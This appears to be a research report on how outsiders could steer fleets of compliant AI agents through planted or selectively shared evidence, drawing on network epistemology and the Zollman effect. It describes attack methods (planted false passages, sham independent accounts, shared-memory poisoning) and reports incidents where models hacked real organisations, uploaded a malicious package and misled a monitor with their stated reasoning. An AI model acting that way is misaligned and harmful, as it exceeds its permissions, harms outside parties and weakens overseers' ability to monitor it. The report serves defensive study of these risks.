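# Steering fleets of compliant AI agents through false shared beliefs

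## The question and the four ways to corrupt a fleet's beliefs

AI agents are programs in which a language model reads information, decides what to do and acts through software tools. Organisations have begun to run them in fleets of many agents that work side by side and share observations, messages or stored records. Most research on their security has studied attackers who take over an agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 128 papers and notes that most earlier work dealt with individual types of attack, mainly prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts new instructions into the text that an agent reads.

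A compliant agent is one whose actions obey its rules, given what it believes. It acts on what it has read, so an attacker who controls its reading may control its actions. The question is whether an outsider can make a whole fleet do harm by choosing or planting what the agents read, without changing the weights, instructions or goals that each agent's operator gave it.

Philosophers and economists first studied the human version of this problem in network epistemology, a field that models how groups of inquirers share evidence. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence on smoking. In many of its simulations, the scientists settle on the truth, but the policy makers, who also hear from a propagandist, become nearly certain of the falsehood even though the propagandist shares only genuine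 results.

This report uses "belief" as an engineering term, following Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*. A belief is a commitment, grounded in evidence, that an agent system stores, updates, looks up and lets influence its actions. The question doesn't depend on whether a language model believes anything in the sense that a policy maker does, which is a separate dispute.

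### A water network with 120 agents

Suppose a city runs its water network with a fleet of 120 agents. Twenty of them are testing agents, which try out a protective pump setting, B, and record whether the pressure held. B holds pressure in 55% of trials, against 50% for the old setting, A. The agents know A's record well, but they don't know whether B's rate is 55% or 45%.

The other hundred are acting agents, which control the pumps and run no trials. They read the testing agents' reports and follow a rule to use whichever setting is more likely to hold pressure. All of them now run B. The city loses very little if one pump goes back to A, but the harm comes when all hundred switch B off at once and leave the whole network without its protection.

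The numbers follow the model of Weatherall et al., which is a two-armed bandit problem (a choice between two options whose payoffs one learns only by trying them). The acting agents take the role of that model's policy makers, who update on evidence but gather none. One difference is that the policy makers start out sceptical of option B, whereas the acting agents start out using it and have to be persuaded to stop.

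### What one report does to a credence

A credence is a degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, for example, someone who is 80% confident of a possibility has a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences in rival possibilities should add up to 1, so an acting agent with credence 0.6 that B is the better setting has credence 0.4 that it is the worse one. The agent runs B if its credence that B is better is above 0.5, and A if it is below 0.5.

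Bayes' rule gives the size of the change when a report comes in. It is easiest to write in odds, meaning the credence in one possibility divided by the credence in the other:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this report if B is better ÷ chance of this report if B is worse)

An acting agent starts out undecided, with a credence of 0.5, or odds of 1. A testing agent then reports that B held pressure in four trials out of ten. The chance of exactly four in ten is about 0.16 if B's true rate is 55%, and about 0.24 if it is 45%. The ratio of these chances is 0.67, so the acting agent's odds fall from 1 to 0.67 and its credence falls from 0.5 to 0.40. It now prefers A, although neither agent has made a mistake.

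Each success multiplies the odds by 11/9 and each failure by 9/11, so only the surplus of successes over failures matters. A second report of six successes in ten would bring the agent back to exactly 0.5.

B is only a little better than A, so unlucky reports are common. About 26% of honest ten-trial reports will show B failing more often than it succeeds, or roughly five of the twenty reports in each round. An undecided agent that reads all twenty, with the expected 110 successes and 90 failures, ends at a credence of about 0.98 in B. If the same agent reads only five unlucky reports, with four successes each, it ends at about 0.12.

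Real language models follow this rule loosely. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared the shifts in probability that models made after reading a piece of evidence with the shifts implied by the models' own likelihoods. For the models tabulated, the actual shift went in the implied direction in 64% to 76% of cases and was typically a third to a half of the proper size (measured in log odds). Larger models came closer. The largest had under 15 billion parameters, and none had gone through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so these figures are a poor guide to a fleet deployed in late 2026. If they did carry over, the acting agents would need more reports to reach the same belief, which would slow a deception and its correction by the same factor.

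The communication network is the set of links that carry one agent's results to another. An acting agent linked to three testing agents sees three reports a round instead of twenty. A shared record is any store that several agents write to and read from, such as a common memory, a message board or a collection of documents. One entry in it can reach all hundred acting agents without anyone sending it to them.

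### Four kinds of access

An outsider who wants B switched off could try to get at the fleet in four ways. In order of how deep into the fleet the outsider must reach, they are:

1. selective sharing, which means choosing which genuine reports the agents see
2. planted reports, which means placing false statements where the agents will read them as evidence
3. a dishonest member, which means adding an agent to the fleet or controlling one already in it
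4. changed instructions, which means rewriting what an agent is told to do, or its goals or weights

Only selective sharing and planted reports leave every agent uncompromised.

Selective sharing requires only influence over a search ranking, a news digest or the rule a memory system uses to choose which old entries to show. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, isolated its effect using posts about remote work, all drawn from one pool and matched for strength and tone. Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, recommended a remote-first policy in all 50 runs after reading a balanced set of posts. After a set that leaned towards the office, 34 of the 50 runs switched to a hybrid policy. Changing only the order of the posts had no significant effect. But another small model, Gemma 4-e4b, chose hybrid in every run whatever it read, and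 the full 45-post sets had no effect on three agents based on GPT-5.6 that remained significant after statistical correction. So selection alone can change what some models recommend on some questions. Office policy has no correct answer, though, and Usman calls the result a measure of influence, not deception.

An attacker with limited access may still be effective. Weatherall and his co-authors argue that subtler methods are less risky for a propagandist than outright fraud and often work better.

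To plant a report, an attacker needs somewhere to put it, such as a public web page, a document collection that accepts contributions, or a poorly secured data feed. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can alter what an agent's tools return but not its internal state, system prompt or weights. In its experiment, five models judged factual claims from ten retrieved passages. With no false passages, the models were wrong 8% of the time on average. One false passage in ten raised the rate of confident wrong verdicts to 40%, three raised it to 56%, and five raised it hardly any further. All five models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The early plateau is more interesting, because it means an outsider did not need to control most of what the agent read.

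*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studies a set-up closer to the fleet. Every agent follows the same protocol and none tries to deceive the others, but some have read a false passage. In tests of three open models, a false passage relevant to the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by between 0.12 and 0.43 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler typically lowered it by no more than 0.06, so the damage came from the false content, not the extra text.

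A dishonest member is the borderline case, and a large share of the experiments use one. That member has been compromised or was never the operator's agent, while the other members are honest. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the insider has no power over the other agents' prompts, memories or outputs, and can only talk and declare a position like any other member. In the test, three honest agents running GPT-4o had to agree on a point along a line. They agreed in 95% of runs without an insider, 86% with an insider that had only been given hostile instructions, and 83% with one trained to block agreement. The effect is modest, and blocking agreement is different from getting a fleet to agree on something false.

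Experiments with a dishonest member carry over to fleets with no traitor when that member contributes only a false report, because an outsider could have planted the same report. They carry over badly when the member matters because it has a vote or can answer objections round after round. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), where one agent in a group acts as deceiver, about 85% of the eventual damage to the group's verdicts had appeared as soon as the agents first exchanged testimony. This suggests that the false testimony caused most of the damage and that the deceiver's later arguments added little. Scoring can also mislead. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) describes a simulation that inverts the publicly reported actions of some randomly chosen agents and attaches a plausible justification to each. Group success drops sharply past a certain number of such agents, but the sharp drop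 disappears when the score counts the decisions those agents made before the inversion. Much of the apparent collapse came from the inversion itself, not from honest agents changing their minds. Results also vary widely, which makes it harder to generalise. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) puts the success rate of attacks through one manipulated agent mostly between 10% and 98%, depending on task and model.

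Some attacks combine selective sharing with lying. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had colluding agents pick true fragments of news about real rumours and post them through sham accounts that looked independent. The attack succeeded in 74.4% of cases against proprietary models and 70.6% against open ones. The agents lied only about who was speaking, by making it look as if there were many separate witnesses.

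Attacks that change an agent's instructions fall outside the question, because an agent that follows an attacker's orders is no longer the operator's agent, and its beliefs hardly matter. Kim and colleagues sort attackers by their access to the agent (external, user-level or internal), and their external attacker can plant either false data or hidden commands on the same web page. Only the false data is within scope here. A planted report that B failed last night gives an acting agent a reason to switch B off, which the agent weighs under its own rules, whereas a command to switch B off replaces those rules. Their scheme also classes tampering with an agent's memory as an internal attack, the most privileged kind. But a false pump reading in a shared memory doesn't change any agent's instructions or weights, so it counts here as a planted report, however the attacker got in.

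### The argument in four premises

The case for taking this threat seriously runs as follows.

1. What a compliant agent does depends on what it believes.
2. An outsider can make beliefs that a fleet shares false.
3. A shared false belief can produce joint action that does harm.
4. Available defences do not reliably stop this.

The first premise is nearly a truism for any rule that leaves the agent something to judge. The acting agents' rule permits both A and B, and each agent's credence determines which one it chooses. Enforcing the rule with software outside the agent doesn't remove this dependence on credence. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each proposed action against a policy, on the assumption that the policy captures what the user wants. The guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits, such as switching one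 pump to A. Whether a deceived agent should be called "compliant" is debatable, but its pump is off whether or not the term applies.

The second premise is less certain, because it concerns a fleet and most of the experiments above tested single agents or small groups. The outsider needs most of the hundred agents to hold the same false belief at the same time, and the obvious way to achieve that is through a shared record. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) examined three grounds for accepting a claim into such a memory: several sources agree on it, it fits what the memory already holds, or its source has authority. Under each one, some falsehoods still entered the memory and reached the final answer.

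Agents can cause harm jointly without coordinating or even knowing of one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents that pursue their own goals but respond to the same signal take the same action at once and disrupt the environment they share. For example, one seller's small price cut leads a mass of shopping agents to switch simultaneously. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues argue in *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind taxonomy of attacks through the information environment, that a single fabricated financial report could set off such a cascade without the attacker compromising every agent, though they describe this class of attack as more theoretical than the others. The mechanism is plausible and has precedents in financial markets, but those precedents don't demonstrate that it works in a fleet of language-model agents.

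The first three premises establish only that the harm can happen. The argument's practical importance depends on the fourth, which is easy to overstate. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats and reported that none covers a majority of any category of threat. This is weak support for the premise, because the list of threats began as the output of a generative model, the same abstract credits the best framework with 65.3% coverage overall, and a gap in a guidance document doesn't show that a defence would fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) claims, more carefully, that compounding failures across many agents call for system-wide measures, which no single party can put in place alone. The water network, however, has a single operator, which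 could limit how many pumps may change setting within an hour. That limit would prevent the mass switch-off whatever the acting agents believed, so the fourth premise has to hold up against measures as simple as this.

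## Whether an agent that acts on a false belief is still compliant

The first premise, that what a compliant agent does depends on what it believes, carries a judgment about blame. Calling a deceived agent compliant implies that it did its part and that the fault lies with whoever misled it. Some false beliefs do excuse the agent that acts on them, but others come from carelessness or worse. A fleet whose agents form beliefs that way was already defective before any outsider deceived it.

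### The facts and the evidence

*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) discusses a puzzle about ten miners who are all together in either shaft A or shaft B of a flooding mine. The rescuers don't know which shaft, and they have enough sandbags to block only one.

| Action | If the miners are in A | If the miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | All live | All drown |
| Block shaft B | All drown | All live |
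| Block neither | One drowns | One drowns |

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one shaft saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine. Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither, even though the rescuers know this isn't the best option, because blocking the right shaft would save everyone. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz allows for two senses of "ought". The rescuers objectively ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in, but subjectively, given what they know, they ought to block neither.

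An acting agent in the water network can be in the same position. Setting B is better, so objectively the agent ought to keep running it. But if an initially undecided agent has seen only five unlucky reports, its credence in B is 0.12, and subjectively it ought to switch. Compliance is a weaker standard still, because it takes the agent's beliefs as given, whether or not the evidence supports them. An agent that read all twenty reports and badly misjudged them would also comply when it switched B off.

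What an agent subjectively ought to do depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Rescuers who suspect shaft A should still block neither shaft until their credence in A passes 0.9, because only then does blocking A save more than nine miners on average. The acting agents switch at 0.5, as if wrongly switching were no worse than wrongly refusing to switch. If the threshold were 0.9, an undecided acting agent would have to see six unlucky reports, instead of one, before it gave up B. But the testing agents produce about five such reports in every round, so an outsider who chose what the agent read would only have to wait for the next round.

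Pruss (2011) describes Kolodny and MacFarlane's main argument against a purely subjective "ought". An adviser who knows that the miners are in shaft A tells the rescuers to block it. The adviser seems to disagree with the rescuers about what they ought to do, which would make no sense if "ought" referred only to the rescuers' own evidence, on which blocking neither shaft is right. The rescuers want the miners to live, so they have good reason to defer to someone who knows more. An outsider who plants a report acts in the adviser's role, and the deception works because it is normally sensible to defer to better-informed sources.

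### Murder by robots that don't know

In Isaac Asimov's stories, the First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. EBSCO's *The Caves of Steel and The Naked Sun by Isaac Asimov* says the villain of *The Naked Sun* (1957) gets round the Law by "tricking robots into becoming agents of crime". He has robots unknowingly poison a man's drink. The detective, Elijah Baley, points out that the Law only forbids a robot from doing what "to its knowledge" will harm a human being, a qualification that the usual wording leaves out. He adds that a criminal could split a murder into steps and give each to a different robot, so that none of them could recognise the crime.

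The villain doesn't have to alter the Law, and the robots obey it as far as they know. A mass switch-off of the pumps would combine both methods, since the acting agents would be wrong about B and each would switch off only its own pump. But Asimov doesn't treat ignorance as a complete excuse. His robots can suffer irreversible mental collapse when they learn that they unknowingly broke the First Law.

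### The duty to inquire

A robot that cared about the man's life might have asked what was in the glass. An agent with good aims needs true beliefs to achieve them, so it should check what it reads, and check more carefully when a mistake could do more harm. On this view, an agent that is easy to fool isn't well aligned. This is a serious objection because it would make steering a fleet of such agents a problem of ordinary bad engineering.

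The classic statement of the duty comes from the mathematician W. K. Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner suspects that his emigrant ship is unsafe, but an overhaul would be expensive, so he reminds himself of her many safe voyages, trusts in Providence and talks himself into sincere confidence. The ship sinks with her passengers. Clifford holds the owner guilty of their deaths despite his sincerity, because the evidence he had gave him "no right to believe" that the ship was sound. In Clifford's view, he would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Clifford also rejects lack of time as an excuse, saying that a man too busy to study the evidence "should have no time to believe". In another example, the members of a society publish grave charges against innocent people whom a fair inquiry would easily have cleared, and Clifford blames every member.

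Clifford's essay was controversial from the start. According to Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876*, Matthew Arnold criticised it sharply and William James answered it twenty years later. The obvious objection is that nobody can check everything, and Clifford granted that nobody can test even a hundredth of what is known. He also thought people often have a duty to act on probabilities that don't yet justify belief.

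The water network shows how many trials universal checking would require. To reach a credence of 0.98 in B without relying on anyone else's reports, an undecided acting agent would need to run about 200 trials itself. A hundred such agents would need 20,000, a hundred times as many as the testing agents run in a round. The operator built a fleet to avoid this repeated testing.

The shipowner also differs from a deceived agent because he already had doubts and chose to stifle them. If he had ordered the overhaul and the shipyard had forged the certificate, most of the blame would fall on the shipyard, unless the forgery was obvious. An acting agent that reads a well-made planted report is like the owner with the forged certificate. Selective sharing leaves even less evidence of deception, because checking a report against the testing agent's log would only confirm it. At most, the agent could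 notice that fifteen reports were missing, if it knew how many to expect.

Thinking harder about the same material doesn't count as inquiry either. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, used only true posts to mislead agents about rumours, as in *Lying with Truths*, and then tested whether a review would catch the mistake. Five agents read the posts and reported their conclusions. A judge agent then reviewed the posts and the five reports, with no new evidence, and still accepted more than half of the rumours. A majority vote among the five, which also added no new evidence, did no better.

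The reply succeeds for the individual agent but is weaker for the fleet. With almost no extra work, one agent could count the incoming reports and warn all hundred acting agents that some were missing. If nobody gave any agent that job, the operator is responsible for the failure.

### Three verdicts, and the tests that separate them

An agent that acts on a false belief may deserve any of these verdicts:

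- Blameless error. A careful agent with the same evidence and the same means of checking would have believed the same thing.
- Negligent belief. The evidence pointed the other way, or a cheap check would have exposed the mistake, and the agent didn't follow it up.
- Wilful misreading. The agent registered the contrary evidence and explained it away because the false belief allowed it to carry on. Clifford's shipowner belongs here.

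The amount of harm an agent causes doesn't determine whether it was compliant. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) draws a comparison with negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time, not by how it turned out.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed its assessment of one set of incidents within about six weeks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes hacking exercises in which models had to find hidden information on a fictional target. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic concluded that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that these systems were simulations, and that the failure was closer to an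 operational one than to misalignment.

In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and reversed that judgement. It found that the models' reasoning was biased and that they had acted recklessly. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. No outsider had planted the false belief, and each run involved a single agent, so the incidents are not examples of the attack on a fleet. They are relevant here because Anthropic ran experiments that can distinguish between the three verdicts.

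The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while stating repeatedly in its written reasoning that the internet was simulated. If this was a blameless error, a fresh copy of the model should have made it too. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident in isolation to separate copies, which judged 79% of the output to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted incoming evidence as coming from real systems in about 1% of its actions.

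That comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies hadn't read the assurance that there was no internet access. A strong prior belief can rationally outweigh one clue, but not easily hundreds. Suppose the assurance justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each clue was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent clues would then make the real internet more likely. The clues weren't fully independent, since a thorough replica would produce all of them, but Mythos 5 could only explain them that way by assuming that someone had copied a large part of the internet for an exercise.

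The main evidence of negligence is whether the agent checked its belief. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, and Anthropic called the model's assessment "not only biased but also negligent". In another incident, an unnamed research model tested this at length and still decided that it was inside a replica of the internet. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence from that period pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% in the model's own reasoning.

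Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the name matched and the network could reach it. Hu and colleagues cite this as an example of an inference that the evidence didn't support. When Anthropic interrupted replays of the incident to ask who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it didn't. This is a clear case of negligence because the question was simple and the model almost never asked it unprompted.

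Anthropic tested whether changing the belief would change the action by replaying the incidents with edited transcripts. Extra proof that the company was real made little difference to Opus 4.7, which acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 acted on its false belief about permission and stopped when someone corrected it, as the first premise predicts.

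Mythos 5 behaved differently. Shortly before it committed to uploading the package, cues that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. It is hard to call an agent like this deceived, because its belief had so little effect on its actions. That would also make it harder for an outsider to steer with false reports or for its operator to correct with true ones.

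Showing wilful misreading would require signs that the model had registered the truth, and there are some. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of answers when promised privacy, and in 13% otherwise. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning called the environment simulated. For 44 of them, a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text produced text suggesting a real environment. But the tool's output can be false, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of being dishonest.

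Mythos 5 may also simply have continued what it was already doing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when three more turns followed. The case for negligence is strong, but wilful misreading has not been ruled out.

The model's stated belief that everything was simulated also misled an automated monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when it could not. Agents in a fleet read one another's conclusions much as the monitor read that reasoning.

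Developers can train some of this negligence away. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a version trained on more tasks where the right response to an obstacle was to stop. The median score for biased reasoning fell from 4 to 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more bias. In a simulated rerun of the incidents, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only when they stated, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so those runs are hard to interpret.

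The duty to inquire therefore matters in practice, since developers can make agents harder to fool. But the transcripts were full of contrary evidence that a more careful agent could have used. A competent outsider would try to leave no such evidence, and if they succeeded, extra care would help the agent little. The first premise requires that a blameless agent can be deceived, and the Anthropic incidents neither confirm nor refute this.

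### Aligned agents in a misaligned group

Even if every agent is blameless, the group may not do what its operator wants. Großmann argues that a group of aligned agents need not be aligned, and four sets of experiments support the claim. De Marzo and colleagues found that conformity drives a population away from its members' own default positions. Shen and colleagues built organisations from models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and these organisations met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared cooperative goal and found that private communication could lead them to pursue conflicting ones. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order in which agents interacted substantially altered the group's decisions.

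Großmann admits that these studies use different notions of alignment and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, which weakens the argument considerably. De Marzo and colleagues count an agent as aligned when it follows its default position, so an agent that changed its position because of good evidence would count as misaligned. A group can also look misaligned simply because researchers hold it to a standard they never gave its members.

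The water network has this gap. The acting agents' rule doesn't limit how many pumps may change at once. If all hundred switch to A, every agent has complied, but the network has failed a requirement that the operator had in mind and never gave to anyone. This can happen without deception. In about 7% of cases, a complete and honest first round of twenty reports would contain more failures than successes, and a hundred undecided agents that read it would all choose A at once.

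## How communication structure shapes what a group believes

The 7% risk that an honest first round turns all hundred acting agents against setting B depends on every agent reading all twenty reports. If each agent reads only three of them, the share of agents that wrongly prefer A rises to about 23% on average, but all hundred will almost never prefer it at once.

Most work on this trade-off uses one model from network epistemology. Everyone in the model is honest and there is no propagandist, so it shows how badly a group can go wrong without interference.

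### The model, step by step

The model comes from *Learning from Neighbours* (1998), in which the economists Bala and Goyal studied how people learn about an unfamiliar option, such as a new crop, from those around them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman applied it to scientists who must choose between an established treatment and a new one. His version, which he simulated in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), works as follows.

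1. There are two options, A and B, as in the water network, though B's advantage over A may be larger or smaller.
2. Each agent starts with a random credence that B is better.
3. In each round, every agent tries the option it currently favours a fixed number of times.
4. Each agent sees its own results and those of its neighbours (the agents it has links to), and updates its credence by Bayes' rule.
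5. The rounds continue until either every agent uses A, or every agent has a credence above 0.9999 that B is better.

These agents fall short of ideal reasoners in two ways. They always pick what looks best now and never try an option just to learn about it. They also learn from their neighbours' results but not from their neighbours' choices. An ideal reasoner who saw a neighbour switch to A would suspect that the neighbour had seen bad results elsewhere. Bala and Goyal left such inferences out to keep the mathematics manageable.

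Zollman's 2010 version drops the assumption that B has only two possible success rates. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) explains that each agent in this version has two numbers for an option, α and β, which work roughly like counts of past successes and failures. The agent estimates the success rate as α/(α + β). An agent that starts with α = 2 and β = 2 has an estimate of 0.5, which falls to 6/14, or 0.43, after four successes in ten trials. The starting numbers lie between 0 and 4, so early results can change an agent's estimate a lot. Zollman ran this version for 10,000 rounds and again found that groups with fewer links were more often right.

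### Why a group that gives up on the better option stays wrong

Trials of A provide no information about B, so once every agent uses A, a group that wrongly gave up B can't discover its mistake. But a group that wrongly favours B keeps testing it and will eventually see that B is worse.

Zollman illustrates this with four medical researchers whose credences that a new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two favour the treatment, so only they test it. The treatment is better, but both get a discouraging result. Such a result has a 40% chance if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. They share their results, and the four credences fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody now favours the treatment, so nobody tests it again. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

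If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her credence would have fallen to about 0.56 and she would have run another test. Sharing the evidence made every researcher better informed, but it also led them all to stop testing.

The same thing can happen in an infinitely large group. The 1996 version of Bala and Goyal's *Learning from Neighbors* describes infinitely many agents along a line, where each sees the agent on either side and everyone sees a "Royal Family" of five agents. All the agents start out mildly in favour of B, and each tries it once per round. If all five royals fail in the first round, every other agent sees five failures and at most three successes (its own and its two neighbours'). That surplus of at least two failures is enough to make everyone switch to A permanently. If B succeeds 55% of the time, the chance that all five royals fail is 0.45⁵,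 or about 2%. Without the Royal Family, the same group is certain to settle on B.

Experiments with people suggest the same. In *Learning in Networks*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues found that a Royal Family network was more likely to sustain a wrong consensus than the other two large networks they tested. However, their subjects saw one another's guesses, not the underlying evidence.

The water network avoids part of this trap because the operator has told twenty agents to test B whatever they believe. It would fall into the trap if the testing agents chose what to test based on their own credences, or if the operator stopped testing B once every pump ran A. In either case, a false belief would only have to last until the tests stopped. After that, the fleet would get no new evidence to correct it, even if the outsider had gone.

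### Slower, but more often right

Zollman compared three networks: a cycle, in which each agent is linked only to its two neighbors; a wheel, which is a cycle with one agent linked to everyone; and a complete network, in which everyone is linked to everyone else. He simulated each 10,000 times at several sizes of up to about ten agents. The cycle reached the truth most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was by far the fastest. The tendency of sparser networks to reach the truth more often is now known as the Zollman effect.

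He then tested every possible network of three to six agents. Density, the share of possible links that exist, predicted success better than any other common measure, and denser networks succeeded less often. In the six-agent networks, agents found the truth in roughly 80% to 90% of runs, and the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. In four of the five most accurate of these networks, removing any one link would have split the group in two.

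To see why, Zollman compared the complete six-agent network with the most accurate one. After a disappointing round, four times as many agents switched options in the complete network. When only one agent was still trying B, that agent was almost three times as likely to stop in the next round if the network was complete. An unlucky run of results reaches everyone in a complete network, but only a few agents in a sparse one. The agents who don't see those results go on testing B, and what they find can later persuade the rest to try B again.

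Bayes' rule limits how often a complete network can fail. If B really is better, the chance that honest results will ever favour the opposite conclusion by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. Everyone in a complete network has the same evidence, so the group abandons B only when that evidence outweighs the starting credence of the member most optimistic about B. Averaged over random starting credences, a group of N agents fails at most 1/(N − 1) of the time, which is about 11% for ten agents, 5% for twenty and 1% for a hundred.

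The sparse network's advantage therefore comes from disagreement that lasts long enough for the evidence to build up. Zollman's 2010 paper calls this "transient diversity" and gives two ways to produce it: limit what agents see, or give them extreme starting beliefs that take a lot of evidence to change. In a passage quoted on Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* page, Zollman warns that doing both makes the disagreement "too stable" and leaves the group worse off than either alone. But a community can also do harm by taking too long to agree on a theory that works, as Wu and O'Connor (2023) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*

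### The effect needs a hard problem

In Zollman's simulations, B succeeded 50.1% of the time, so it was extremely hard to tell from A. He wrote that the ranking of the three networks would stay the same under any other settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) checked this with at least 10,000 runs of each combination of settings, varying B's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the trials per round from 1 to 6,000, and the group size from 4 to 100.

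Most parameter combinations showed no effect. With ten agents and 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network was less than two percentage points when B succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage grew when agents ran fewer trials per round, because small samples mislead more often, and shrank as the group grew. With a hundred agents and B at 50.1%, the complete network reached the correct belief in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in 100%, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977. The complete network's failure rate of 0.88% is just under the ceiling of 1/99 (about 1.01%).

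Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model. They conclude that fewer links help only when the options are close, the group is small and each batch of data is small, and otherwise just slow the group down. They also find it odd to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. Agents that are more stubborn or more willing to explore would protect the group from a hasty decision without withholding data from anyone.

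The water network's problem is fairly hard by this standard. B succeeds 55% of the time, well above the point where the effect vanished, but each report covers only ten trials, so it is about as informative as a 1,000-trial report on an option that succeeds 50.5% of the time. If the twenty testing agents chose what to test by their own credences, fewer links among them could make them slightly more accurate. But they test B whatever they believe, which makes them more like the exploring agents in a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman that Rosenstock and colleagues also re-ran. The cycle did better when those agents spent 5% of their trials on the option they didn't favour, but the complete network did better when they spent 35%. Both differences shrank as the problem got easier.

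Fewer links, then, are not always safer. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, his survey of the field, Zollman (2025) writes that there is no unequivocal answer to whether more connections are good or bad for reliable belief. It depends on the learning problem and on how the agents behave.

### Whether language models pass on what they know

In the model, every result reaches each neighbour intact and permanently affects that neighbour's credence. That is plausible for a pump report of two numbers. But language-model agents often summarise what they have read and reply to one another in prose, and they can lose evidence in the process.

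Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured this loss with a test called DelibTrace. They had GPT-5 break each of 710 ethical disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news stories into at most 15 short facts. GPT-5 also marked the critical facts, the ones that could change someone's judgment of the issue if left out. It then divided the facts into four overlapping sets, each coherent but incomplete. Each agent received one set, a yes-or-no question and a side to take.

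Each agent first wrote a post that used all its facts. Then, in each of three rounds, it read its neighbours' latest posts and rewrote its own. Its instructions were to keep the facts it knew and the details of the event as far as possible. The links between agents formed a complete network, a tree or a chain. After each round, a language model checked which facts still appeared in any agent's post. The table gives the share of critical facts that survived all three rounds.

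| Model | Ethics: complete | Ethics: tree | Ethics: chain | News: complete | News: tree | News: chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.465 | 0.353 | 0.360 | 0.322 | 0.276 | 0.273 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.767 | 0.774 | 0.775 | 0.648 | 0.619 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.783 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.709 |

The first posts contained almost every critical fact, but by the end the groups had lost about 22% to 72% of them. Most of the loss came from the discussion itself. GPT-4.1 agents that rewrote their news posts three times without seeing anyone else's lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% for those in the complete network.

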